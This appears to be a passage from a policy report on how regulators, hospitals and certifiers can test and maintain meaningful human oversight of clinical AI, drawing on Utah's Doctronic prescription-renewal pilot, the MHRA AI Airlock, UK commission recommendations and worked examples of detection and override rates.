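*Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) is less specific. Its first general requirement is human oversight and control. Developers and others must establish clear procedures for intervention and review, particularly in critical situations, and tell people when they are dealing with a machine. The catalogue gives detailed recommendations for six principles, such as fairness and privacy, but human control is not among them. A program could meet the requirement whether its reviewers catch 80% of its errors or 20%.

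Hille and colleagues quote an older list of recommendations for autonomous weapons from the engineering association IEEE. The list includes audit trails, clearly identifiable operators and behaviour that operators can predict. An auditor can verify the first two from records. Testing predictability requires an experiment in which operators try to anticipate what the system will do.

A product certificate would be more useful if it reported test results instead of only a pass. It could list the software version, the type of clinician tested, and the detection rate and false override rate with their margins of error. A hospital that employs mostly trainees could then see if the manufacturer had tested only specialists.

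### Developers

Software changes often, and reviewing every version takes time. A regulator could instead certify the company's quality system and review its individual products more lightly.

The FDA tried certifying developers in its Software Precertification pilot, which began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Roche and the small non-profit Tidepool. The agency planned to appraise companies on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. Companies that did well would have had a shorter review, or none at all for some low-risk products. In its 2022 final report, the FDA concluded that it could not practically run such a programme under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation. The pilot therefore left little evidence on whether certified companies make safer products.

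Rademakers and colleagues overstate what the pilot achieved when they describe the FDA as having adopted this approach. They report that the CORE-MD consortium reached no consensus on recommending it, and warn that small and medium-sized companies and academic institutions could find the requirements very difficult or impossible to meet. A university hospital that has written a single sepsis alert, for instance, has no record of earlier products to present. The experts consulted were more willing to make concessions for low-risk products than for trusted companies, and 88% agreed that low-risk products with a clear benefit could reach the market with less evidence if formal follow-up was required.

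The United Kingdom has considered a similar idea called "earned autonomy", in which the company, not its software, gains the autonomy. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) record a discussion on 23 February of whether developers with a strong record of responsible practice could have a more streamlined review before sale. The chair stressed that the model was theoretical and not under active development. Members disagreed about its merits and feasibility and wanted a clear statement of the problem it would solve. They thought it would depend on how well a company monitors its products in use, and on its culture and digital capability. They also noted that it could spare well-run companies unnecessary repetition in a regulatory system already under strain.

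A company's record is weak evidence about human control in particular. The detection rate depends on the product's errors, its screen and its users, all of which can differ between products. Cardiologists may reliably correct a company's heart scan software, but the company may still know little about how night-shift trainees will use its CT software. Certifying the company could reasonably shorten the review of its test methods, but the regulator would still need the test results for each product.

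A model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, would go further and license companies to deliver clinical services through AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a new company would receive a provisional licence for two years, then a full one if its performance at least equals that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state has not decided on an application within 90 days, it must automatically issue the provisional licence on the basis of the company's sworn statement. A licence issued this way might reflect only a shortage of staff at the regulator. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa. The American Medical Association takes the opposite position in its October framework for agentic AI, which holds that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, in *AMA*).

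### Hospitals

An accreditor can examine what a product regulator never sees, such as rotas, override logs and who answers the phone at night. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. The guidance is voluntary, and the two organisations planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification. Another accreditor, URAC, launched an accreditation for health care AI in 2025, with separate tracks for developers and users.

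These programmes cover AI governance as a whole, and human control is only one part of it. A hospital could have a committee, a policy and a training course while its radiologists have no time to question the software. To assess human control, an accreditor could ask who is allowed to suspend the CT software at three in the morning, then call that person to check that they can be reached.

Utah's draft law on clinical AI would make some of this compulsory. Nonalgorithmic reports that hospitals would have to answer six questions in writing for every AI tool:

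- Which version is running?
- Which of the law's three classes does it belong to?
- On which patients does the hospital use it?
- Who may act on its output, and when must a clinician review or overrule it?
- Whom does the hospital inform when it fails?
- Who is legally answerable?

The state would enforce these duties through the hospital's licence, which would give them more force than a voluntary certificate would. The draft would also forbid hospitals from requiring clinicians to use a tool as a condition of employment, which would give some protection to those who refused.

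A hospital needs information from the developer to answer such questions well. From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how it performs. Utah's draft would have hospitals obtain this information before deploying a tool. A small hospital may struggle to get it from a large vendor.

### Reviewers

Utah's draft also lists five practices that do not count as meaningful review. Three are spot-checking a sample, looking at outputs only after patients have received them, and verifying only that the software ran or that someone filled in the form. The other two are letting outputs take effect unless a clinician objects, and arrangements in which a heavy workload, lack of time or lack of information keeps the clinician from judging each output. None of the five concerns the reviewer's skill. Certifying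 reviewers would fill that gap, but it could not make up for an excessive workload.

No widely recognised credential for overseeing clinical AI appears to exist. Breast screening offers a model for one. American rules require physicians who interpret mammograms to have read at least 960 in the previous 24 months, and readers in the UK's screening programme regularly assess sets of difficult test cases. A credential for AI reviewers could require regular practice in the task, some of it without AI, and a test that includes wrong AI outputs.

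A single test is imprecise, however. Suppose a reviewer sees 20 planted errors and has to catch at least 10 to pass. About one in eight reviewers with a true detection rate of 60% would fail, while about one in 20 with a true rate of only 30% would pass. Combining the results of several tests over a year would be fairer than relying on one. The test also needs a limit on false overrides.

American hospitals already grant physicians privileges for specific procedures and can withdraw them. They could do the same for reviewing the output of a particular AI function. A radiologist with the privilege to review AI output on head CTs would need a separate one for mammograms, since expertise in the task appears to protect against errors better than general knowledge of AI.

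Reviewers also have to practise as a team taking over from the software. The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation* recommends simulations outside the care environment and dry runs inside it, in which staff follow the procedure for a hazardous situation. These exercises test the procedure and the organisation as well as the individual. For example, a dry run on the clinical lead's day off will show whether anyone else has the password to suspend the software.

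### A scope of practice and a safety case

Liu and Liu, whose A0 to A4 scale grades a system's autonomy, propose two documents that could bring these separate judgements together. An *automation scope of practice* records what a system may do and under which conditions, much as a nurse's scope of practice lists the procedures a nurse may perform. An *autonomy safety case* links that authority to evidence from the deployment and states the remaining risks. Safety cases, which are common in industries such as nuclear power, set out the argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use, with evidence for each step.

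Because the documents are linked, a permission can lapse when its support fails. Liu and Liu propose then withholding, downgrading or suspending the action. For example, if the blood pressure product lost access to laboratory results, it could no longer renew prescriptions by itself (A3) but could still prepare them for a physician's approval (A2). Liu and Liu do not claim to have shown that this makes delegated action safe, and they call for studies of its feasibility and the work it creates.

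Liu and Liu propose limiting even a competent robot's authority by how recoverable its failures are, and this principle is also useful for prescriptions. If the software wrongly renews a mild blood pressure drug, a physician can usually correct the mistake the next day. A wrongly renewed blood thinner could cause a serious bleed before anyone notices, although a delayed renewal could also cause a stroke. A clinic might therefore send requests for blood thinners to a physician urgently, however accurate the software is.

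Utah already has a document that resembles a scope of practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of a 12-month pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions, with physician review decreasing in stages. The system may renew 192 listed drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start or change treatments, or renew controlled substances. It has to verify the patient's identity, examine a photograph of the label or bottle, and check a prescription database for a more recent prescription. Complex or conflicting cases go to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any time.

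The agreement is weaker as a safety case. The company's safety protocol lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no figure that the system must reach to pass. Even a high rate could reflect light review. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether the AI should have access to the patient's existing health record. A reviewer without that record may be unable to tell that the AI has missed something.

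Under the agreement, the state's licensing division also will not take certain enforcement action against a provider who is only the named prescriber for an AI renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients keep their usual legal remedies. Protecting these providers is fairer than punishing them for a decision they did not make. But the name on the prescription then no longer identifies a person who controls it, so the document should name someone who does.

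The table sketches a one-page certificate, with invented figures, for the blood pressure product's automatic renewals. The rows on evidence and remaining risks summarise the safety case, and the other rows set out the scope of practice.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Renewal of existing blood pressure prescriptions at one clinic, software version 4.2, level A3 |
| Permitted actions | Send a 90-day renewal to the pharmacy if the drug is on the clinic's list, the dose is unchanged, and blood pressure and blood tests from the last six months are within set limits |
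| Limits | No new drugs, dose changes or controlled substances. Pregnant patients and patients with kidney failure go to a physician |
| Reviewer | A named physician, or a named deputy, checks every renewal by noon on the next working day, with at most 40 to check per day. Either can cancel a renewal until the pharmacy dispenses it |
| Evidence | The software approved no dangerous renewal in a test of 3,000 requests. Reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors and wrongly cancelled 2% of correct renewals |
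| Remaining risks | A patient may take a wrong tablet before the check. The record may omit drugs from other clinics |
| Suspension | Any serious harm, loss of laboratory data, an untested software update, or a working day without a reviewer. Renewals then wait for a physician's approval (A2) |
| Issuer and expiry | The clinic's medication safety committee, for 12 months |
| Not assessed | Whether patients are better off than with renewals by a physician |

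The entry on the reviewer must not describe the next-day check as approval. Under Utah's draft, the check would not count as meaningful review either, because it may come after the patient has received the tablets. A patient who collects a prescription the same afternoon depends entirely on the software, so the test of 3,000 requests is more important evidence for them than the check. The test result is compatible with a true rate of up to about one dangerous renewal in 1,000.

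The committee in this example works for the clinic that would save money by using the software. Its certificates would be more credible if a pharmacist from outside the clinic took part, or if an accreditor inspected a sample of them.

### The labelling gap

Hille and colleagues warn of a "labelling gap", in which people treat the label of meaningful human control as proof that using a system is justified. They argue that control and responsible use require separate judgements. A system could be under meaningful human control and still be irresponsible to use in a particular setting. Whether its use is responsible depends on the institution, the patients' values and medicine's existing rules for decisions and liability.

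The renewal software shows how this could happen. Suppose a patient who has taken a blood pressure drug for ten years has lost a lot of weight and may no longer need it. Every renewal could meet the certificate's requirements, with a competent physician checking it the next day. But a visit might have led to a conversation about stopping the drug, and the certificate does not show whether such patients should have automatic renewals.

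Something similar arose in Utah's pilot. On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the agreement and recommended suspending the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce reasoned in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. This addressed the fear of unsupervised prescribing, but having a reviewer does not establish how many errors the reviewer catches or whether patients benefit from the AI.

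The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months after the pilot's launch, reports no serious safety incidents and no disagreement between the AI and a clinician with more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most of those measurements for later stages. Assessing safety before benefit is reasonable for a small pilot under full review, but it would be a poor basis for permanent permission.

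One reply to Hille and colleagues is that a certificate need not claim so much, because it can be narrow, conditional and revocable. Utah's agreement covers one task, expressly does not endorse the product, and forbids the company to mention the agreement in advertising without written approval. Either the office or the company can end it at any time for any reason. In the EU, notified bodies can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate of an AI system that no longer meets the requirements.

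This reply is convincing about the wording of a certificate but less so about how people will read it. The agreement states that it is not an "endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI, yet the office's public page announces that the office "has approved" the pilot. Few patients will notice that the approval refers to the pilot, not the AI. A certificate also becomes harder to revoke over time, because a clinic that has given its physicians other work while the software handles prescription renewals may have nobody to take over.

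A certificate can narrow the gap by stating what its issuer did not assess, as the last row of the example does. The clinic would then have to decide separately whether to use the software, and give its reasons. For the renewals, the clinic might let patients skip two visits in a row but not a third.

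## Keeping control effective after approval

A certificate describes the software, the reviewers and the workload as they were during testing. Clinicians who checked every output closely in the first month may check less in the second year. Experienced staff leave, trainees take over, and long use of the software may weaken the skills people need to catch its errors, although the evidence for that is mixed. The software can also become less accurate without being modified. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* attributes this to changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment and coding systems, among other things. For instance, if a hospital replaces its CT scanner, the head CT software may begin to miss more haemorrhages, and radiologists who have learned to trust it will have no particular reason to check more closely.

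An assessor can require the manufacturer and the hospital to keep measuring human control after approval, to test it again after certain changes, and to give the software more independence only in stages.

### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control. When software is consistently accurate, users may come to check it less, so the same review step would catch fewer errors than it did at approval. The AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which the MHRA works with developers to see how existing rules apply to real products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, which the agency selected from 51 applications.

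Three of the case studies considered how clinicians' review of AI outputs might decrease. TORTUS, a voice tool that drafts notes from consultations, had a precision of 0.989 in real-world conditions, meaning that roughly 99% of what it produced was correct. Workshop participants thought that clinicians who see such results may review less carefully and miss the remaining errors. The case study of Safe Summarisation, NHS England's tool for summarising hospital stays at discharge, raised the possibility that reviews become shallower without anyone deciding that they should. The case study of DeepX AI, which sorts skin lesions by cancer risk, explored a deliberate reduction, in which a plan agreed in advance with regulators might let clinicians confirm progressively fewer of its outputs.

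This evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The claim that scrutiny fades is based on the opinions of workshop participants, and the programme did not measure how reviewers' behaviour changed over time. The case studies are developers' accounts of their own products, and DeepX took part only in a simulation. The finding is consistent with the trials on automation bias, but an assessor cannot tell from it how fast or how far control fades.

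Checking less is not always a fault. Some of the programme's expert advisers wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians acknowledged that their own transcription might not be that accurate. A general practitioner who skims the account of a sore throat but reads the drug doses closely is using limited time well. The danger is that they start to read the doses less closely too. Participants therefore preferred a measure that combines the frequency and severity of errors.

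TORTUS also showed how a test before approval can mislead. Its developers tested two safeguards in a virtual environment and then on real consultations. One removed invented content and worked in both settings. The other blocked attempts to manipulate the software. It kept the tool within its purpose in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in practice, because real users were not trying to manipulate the tool. About 39% of real notes showed signs of content outside the tool's purpose without active safeguards, compared with about 20% with them. If such a note includes an unrequested diagnosis, the function has moved from A0 to A1 on Liu and Liu's scale, and a clinician who is only checking the transcription may not evaluate the diagnosis.

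The MHRA recommends that manufacturers monitor whether oversight remains meaningful in practice and reassess it like any other risk control when performance changes. It also lists, for its own consideration, guidance on how to show that oversight is meaningful.

### Signs that control is fading

The easiest sign to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. It combines the errors they catch with the correct outputs they wrongly change. With *e* for the software's error rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false override rate:

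override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

A low rate can therefore come from software that makes few errors or from reviewers who catch few of them. The table compares two invented hospitals.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 80 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 16 (80%) | 16 (20%) |
| Correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change | 5 | 5 |
| Total overrides | 21 | 21 |
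| Wrong results after review | 9 | 69 |

Both hospitals have an override rate of 2.1%, but patients at hospital B receive more than seven times as many wrong results. A falling rate is just as ambiguous, because it should fall after an update that removes errors but will also fall if reviewers stop checking the results.

Hospitals can follow up each override to find out whether the clinician was right. This shows whether reviewers are rejecting too many correct outputs, but it would not distinguish the two hospitals, because clinicians were right in 16 of 21 overrides at both. However, 4 of the 979 accepted outputs at hospital A are wrong, compared with 64 of 979 at hospital B. An independent expert checking a random 200 accepted outputs at each hospital would expect to find about one error at A and 13 at B. An audit of control should therefore always include outputs that clinicians accepted.

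A separate record should also be kept of cases in which a clinician correctly doubted the software but deferred to it. A cluster of these cases suggests that staff notice errors but lack the time or authority to act on them, so more training in spotting errors would not help.

Review time and edit depth (how much of a draft the clinician changes) are indirect signs of attention, which the Airlock workshops also considered. A physician who approves a four-page discharge summary in five seconds has not read it. But a longer time does not prove attention, since the physician may have answered the phone. An experienced reviewer may also be fast and accurate. Comparing review time with draft length is more informative. If physicians spend eight seconds on every summary, whether it has one page or six, they are probably not reading the long ones.

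Planting known errors directly measures how well staff detect them. Airport X-ray machines already insert images of weapons into scans of real luggage and then notify the screener that the item was not real. A hospital could add stored scans with known errors to the radiologists' queue, as long as the system keeps any report on them out of patients' records. Staff should know that the hospital plants errors, but not when it does so.

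When few errors are planted, it is hard to tell whether reviewers' performance has changed. If reviewers catch 60% of 20 planted errors in one quarter and 40% of 20 in the next, the difference could easily be chance. With 100 planted errors in each quarter, the same 20-point difference would be about 2.9 times its standard error, which is hard to explain by chance. A small clinic could pool its results with those of other clinics that use the same software in a similar way.

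The MHRA warns that a statistically detectable change may not matter clinically. The break-even detection rate, which was 38% in the head CT example, is one clinically meaningful threshold for human control. If detection fell from 60% to 45%, the hospital should look for the cause. If it fell below 38%, the hospital would have to change the workload, the screen or the reviewers, or suspend the software.

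### Twelve deployments without formal follow-up

Perhaps few hospitals collect such figures. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The researchers responded with a six-point checklist for governance from design to maintenance.

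The 12 studies did not report an organised way for clinicians to monitor the software's performance and pass their observations to the people who update it, which AMIA would call the learning loop. A hospital may have had such a mechanism that its study left out, because researchers writing about a launch have little reason to describe staffing two years later. Yesil goes too far in concluding that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", since clinicians at these hospitals may well have gone on reviewing individual outputs. Yesil's article names neither the review's authors nor its journal, so readers cannot easily check how the reviewers chose the studies.

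Even so, the result suggests that an assessor should ask the hospital to name the person who will examine the override logs and audit results, and to state how often they will do so, how many paid hours they will have for it, and what they are authorised to do if control has weakened. A hospital that cannot answer before launch is unlikely to organise this afterwards.

Regulations from 2024 already require manufacturers selling devices in Great Britain to monitor how those devices perform after sale. But the MHRA notes that regulators typically act on identifiable incidents. A gradual loss of users' attention produces no such incident until an error gets through and someone recognises it.

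### When an update calls for a new test

Manufacturers of clinical AI may want to change their software several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree in advance with the assessing body which changes it may make, what evidence each change needs and when it must reverse one. In the UK, these bodies are called Approved Bodies and do much the same work as notified bodies in the EU.

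The plan for Safe Summarisation covers changes to prompts, reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring itself. Before a change goes live, the software must pass checks on measures such as invented content, completeness and whether the patient's record supports the summary. The team monitors the same measures in routine use. Clinicians need to calibrate automated scores, and the case study confirmed that having one language model grade another is not enough by itself.

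These checks all concern the software's output. A plan that protects human control would also need to state when the manufacturer must test the reviewers again. The MHRA found that nobody can judge how significant a change is from its technical type alone. For DeepX, having clinicians confirm the output less often might leave the model unchanged but alter the risk to patients and the basis of the original approval.

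Updates that improve a product can also affect human control. Version 1.1 of PANProfiler Colorectal, which analyses images of bowel tissue, performed better than version 1.0 and kept the same intended purpose, decision logic and risk class. Regulators could reasonably treat such an update as minor, but if a product relies on human reviewers, the manufacturer would still have to check that their review removes more errors than it adds.

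A practical rule is to repeat the test whenever a change could plausibly alter the software's error rate, the detection rate, or the false override rate. The size of the test can depend on the change.

| Change | Possible effect on control | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New screen layout, same output | Reviewers overlook a warning | Short usability test |
| Fewer errors of the same kinds | Review adds more errors than it removes | New estimate of all three rates |
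| Different kinds of errors | Reviewers look for the old weaknesses | Test with errors from the new version |
| New users or a heavier workload | Detection falls | Test with those users at that workload |
| Clinicians confirm fewer outputs | Errors reach patients unseen | Full test and fresh approval |

An update can change the kinds of errors the software makes without changing its overall accuracy, so the change is easy to overlook. If the old version of a CT program failed mainly on blurred scans and the new version fails on scans taken after surgery, radiologists will have learned to distrust its results on the wrong scans.

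Several small changes can also add up. In the workshop on a weight-loss product from the company Numan, participants thought a memory of past symptoms, personal advice and clinician-reviewed test results were more like a medical device when combined than separately. Some changes may also go unnoticed, such as when a supplier alters the language model a product depends on. An assessor should therefore require tests at fixed intervals, such as every six months, as well as after known updates.

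Frequent testing is burdensome, and the MHRA fears that manufacturers who are unsure of the rules will submit limited updates for full reassessment, delaying improvements that patients need. A stored set of test cases would reduce the burden, as long as reviewers do not see the same cases often enough to remember them.

### Staged authorisation in the UK

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's main proposal to the L-plates that learner drivers display. A new AI model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and the regulator would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe and performed well in real use. According to HTN, the model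 could start at health care providers that have shown they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls and evidence gathering.

The commission also wants to monitor devices throughout their working lives instead of relying on a single approval. HTN reports that it recommends more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, and fines for those that break the law.

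The commission's minutes compare agentic systems to professionals in training. Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* reports a proposal that such systems demonstrate capability over time before they take on more complex work. The comparison is limited because an update can replace the software overnight, while a trainee surgeon remains the same person. Any authority granted on this basis should therefore apply only to a particular version, or to versions within an agreed change plan.

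Results from supervised stages can also overstate how well human reviewers detect the AI's errors. The first hospitals to take part will probably be well prepared, and their clinicians may watch the system more closely because it is new. They may detect a larger share of errors than other hospitals do two years later, so the regulator would need to keep measuring the detection rate after full authorisation.

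The commission is clearer about the aim of human oversight than about how to test it. In the foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), its leaders write that patients, carers and the public consistently stressed human oversight. The agency's press release lists "meaningful human oversight" among the conditions for public support. Neither that release nor HTN's account mentions a minimum detection rate or a minimum time per case. In workshops with 78 members of the public, the Health Foundation, a charity, found that accuracy was participants' top priority and that they also considered human oversight critical. Where human review lowers accuracy, a regulator would have to choose between the two.

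The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, and MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out first steps for each. This commits the government to act but does not itself change the law. Bone (2026), in *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*, quotes the government's promise of a "world-leading agile approach to AI device regulation", but that promise places no specific duty on manufacturers or hospitals. Staged authorisation, an updated definition of a medical device and the new fines would probably all need new regulations.

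Change control plans are further along. Draft regulations from 2026 provide for them, but only for products that an Approved Body assesses. This excludes most diagnostic tests and all Class I devices, which include many AI products. There is also still no guidance on how to demonstrate meaningful oversight. The Airlock's third phase could supply some of the evidence for it. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that applications for this phase opened alongside the government's response, and that the phase focuses on monitoring devices after sale.

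### Utah's staged prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah has been testing staged autonomy in the pilot described earlier, in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Healthesystems gives the thresholds for physician review. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and Doctronic sends the state a monthly report that includes the physician's decisions. For the next 1,000 patients, clinicians review every AI decision afterwards. A third phase involves even less review. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, counts the review of the first 250 patients among the pilot's "meaningful safeguards".

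The system crosses the delegation boundary when it moves from the first phase, in which it prepares renewals for approval (A2), to the second, in which it sends them itself (A3).

In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and, as TechTarget reports, passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and that the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own. The pilot was still in its first phase when that article was published. The state's AI office has started an independent review.

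At an agreement rate of 91%, physicians would disagree with about 65 of the roughly 720 renewals the AI would recommend per 1,000 requests. They can stop these renewals in the first phase, but in the second a pharmacy may have dispensed the drugs before a physician reviews the decision. Many of the disagreements may be harmless, since the state has reported none with more than a minor-to-moderate risk, and the AI may have been right in some of them. Physicians may also have accepted renewals that were wrong. Only an independent check of both the disputed and the accepted renewals would show how safe the system is without prior approval.

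The threshold of 250 patients is also low for detecting rare harm. If the AI made no dangerous recommendation for any of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 in 1,000 patients. It also sets no required level of performance.

A stricter plan would make each step depend on results. Before physicians stopped approving renewals, the company would have to show a low rate of dangerous errors on several thousand requests with known correct answers. Afterwards, physicians would still have to approve a random sample of renewals before the pharmacy received them. The sample would include some planted errors, and it would show whether the software was getting worse and whether the physicians were still paying attention. It would also keep physicians in practice, so that the state could return all renewals to them if either result was bad.

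## Assessing the costs and benefits of a human-control rule

Utah's pilot concerns one AI system and one task. A legislature that requires human control of clinical AI chooses for many products and hospitals at once, including hospitals whose clinicians catch few errors. A regulatory impact assessment can compare such a rule with the alternatives. For software that reads scans, a legislature has four main options:

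- **No special requirement.** Device law and professional duties apply as usual, and each hospital decides who checks the outputs.
- **Approval of every output.** No result takes effect until a clinician has approved it.
- **Graded requirements.** The law demands more human control as the software's autonomy and the possible harm increase.
- **Autonomy after evidence.** Clinicians approve every output until the manufacturer has shown that the software is safe without approval. After that it may act alone, subject to audits.

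Existing laws resemble these options only roughly. Illinois requires a therapist to approve every AI treatment plan. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is closer to a graded requirement, because it requires oversight to suit the system's risks and autonomy. Utah's pilot moves towards autonomy, but after a fixed number of patients rather than when the evidence meets a set standard.

Many hospitals would have a radiologist check the software's results even if no rule required it, so the assessor should count only what the rule changes. If 70 of 100 similar hospitals already have clinicians approve every output, a law requiring approval changes practice only at the other 30. Its costs and benefits are then less than a third of what they would be if no hospital already did this.

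### What the human is there to do

The benefits of a human-control rule depend on why lawmakers want a human involved. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles for the human, several of them unrelated to accuracy. The clinical examples in the table are illustrations.

| Role | What the person does | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes wrong, unsuitable or biased outputs | A radiologist reports a haemorrhage the software missed |
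| Resilience | Takes over when the system fails | Staff sort scans by urgency during an outage |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for a decision | A physician explains why a patient was refused an operation |
| Dignitary | Treats the patient as a person and not as data | A nurse hears the patient's objections |
| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | A named physician responds to a complaint |
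| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risk | A manager signs a form that nobody reads |
| Friction | Slows the system down | A pharmacist's check holds back a faulty batch of dose changes |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | A clinic retains a reader it no longer needs |
| Interface | Helps people use the system | A physician turns a patient's vague complaint into medical terms |

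The corrective role includes adapting a sound general recommendation to an unusual patient. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk assuming that a blood transfusion is available if needed. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows about the refusal can adjust it.

Each role requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must understand how the system reached it but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs only to be present. Crootof and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers to state the intended role, because otherwise nobody can design the arrangement properly or measure whether it succeeds.

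The assessor should also ask whether an arrangement that takes less clinician time could serve the same purpose. The strong form of the argument from dignity holds that a human presence in itself makes a decision more humane. The weaker form holds that the human does something that protects dignity, such as listening to the patient's side. Clinicians could do this without approving every output. If 2% of 100,000 patients a year asked for a 15-minute conversation about their result, clinicians would spend 500 hours on these conversations, far less than on approving all 100,000 results.

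Human explanations may make decisions more acceptable. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered much more. However, a clinician who does not understand the software's reasoning can only rationalise the decision after the fact. Patients might find that explanation convincing, but this would be a poor reason to count it as a benefit.

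Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but an assessment should list it separately because it benefits clinicians. Crootof and colleagues point out that patients may suffer more injuries if the protected clinicians make results worse. They see the American Medical Association's preference for the term "augmented intelligence" over "artificial intelligence" as a predictable response to the fear of replacement. Assessing friction also requires care, because a pause that prevents harm from a faulty update can delay treatment for other patients.

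### What patients value

British surveys find strong support for human checks. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a survey of 8,000 members of the public. Asked to choose between pairs of priorities, respondents preferred a human check of the AI's outputs to getting test results as quickly as possible by 70% to 30%. They were also asked whether they would be happy for the National Health Service (NHS) to use AI for six tasks. Half were told that staff would check the AI's decisions, and half that staff would not. Support was markedly lower in the group told there would be no checks, with the largest differences for diagnosis and treatment.

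The wording of such questions limits what a legislature can learn from the answers. Respondents had to choose between a human check and speed, without being told how many errors the check would catch. People who want a human check presumably expect it to make the result more reliable, but the survey had no question about whether they would still want one that made results worse.

Other answers suggest that support for checks is conditional. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), a survey of 2,093 adults, asked when people would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional's review. They could choose several answers:

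- 36% said a professional must always review the decisions.
- 27% would accept unreviewed decisions for minor or non-urgent conditions.
- 23% would accept them once AI had proved as accurate as professionals.
- 16% would accept them where this greatly reduced waiting times.

Only 21% of 18- to 24-year-olds insisted on review in every case, compared with 47% of people aged 65 and over. Yet the youngest group was also the most opposed to clinical AI. Opposing the technology is different from wanting a clinician to check it, so a rule that requires approval may not reassure people who would rather the clinic did not use AI.

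Trust in clinicians also depends on their working conditions. In the King's College London survey, 58% of people trusted a doctor more than AI to predict who was at risk of a stroke. The share fell to 45% when the question described the doctor as at the end of a long and busy shift.

Smaller discussions give a better idea of what people expect from a human. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare arranged workshops with 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities. According to a UK government report on the commission's research, participants wanted to be able to speak to a person and to opt out where needed. The carers stressed that AI may miss emotional context. A radiologist in another building who only signs off scans would not meet these expectations.

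Participants in the separate workshops that put accuracy first valued speed only once accuracy and oversight were assured, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. They wanted some oversight for every use, with stricter requirements for diagnosis than for administrative tasks. Of the four options, graded requirements fit these views best. Autonomy after evidence would satisfy some people, but probably not those who want a professional to review every decision about their care.

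Most of this evidence concerns imagined situations. The same government report summarises a review of 32 British studies, few of which examined direct experience of AI in care. Public preferences are a good reason to consider requiring human control, but they do not show that a particular requirement protects patients.

### What review costs

Clinicians' time is the easiest cost to calculate. If a rule applies to 100,000 scans a year and approving each takes two minutes, clinicians will spend about 3,333 hours a year on approvals, roughly the working time of two full-time radiologists.

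In the head CT example, review prevented 11 errors per 1,000 cases when radiologists caught 60% of the software's errors. At that rate, review would prevent 1,100 errors a year and take about three hours of radiologists' time per error prevented. If an hour of a radiologist's time costs €60, preventing one error costs about €180.

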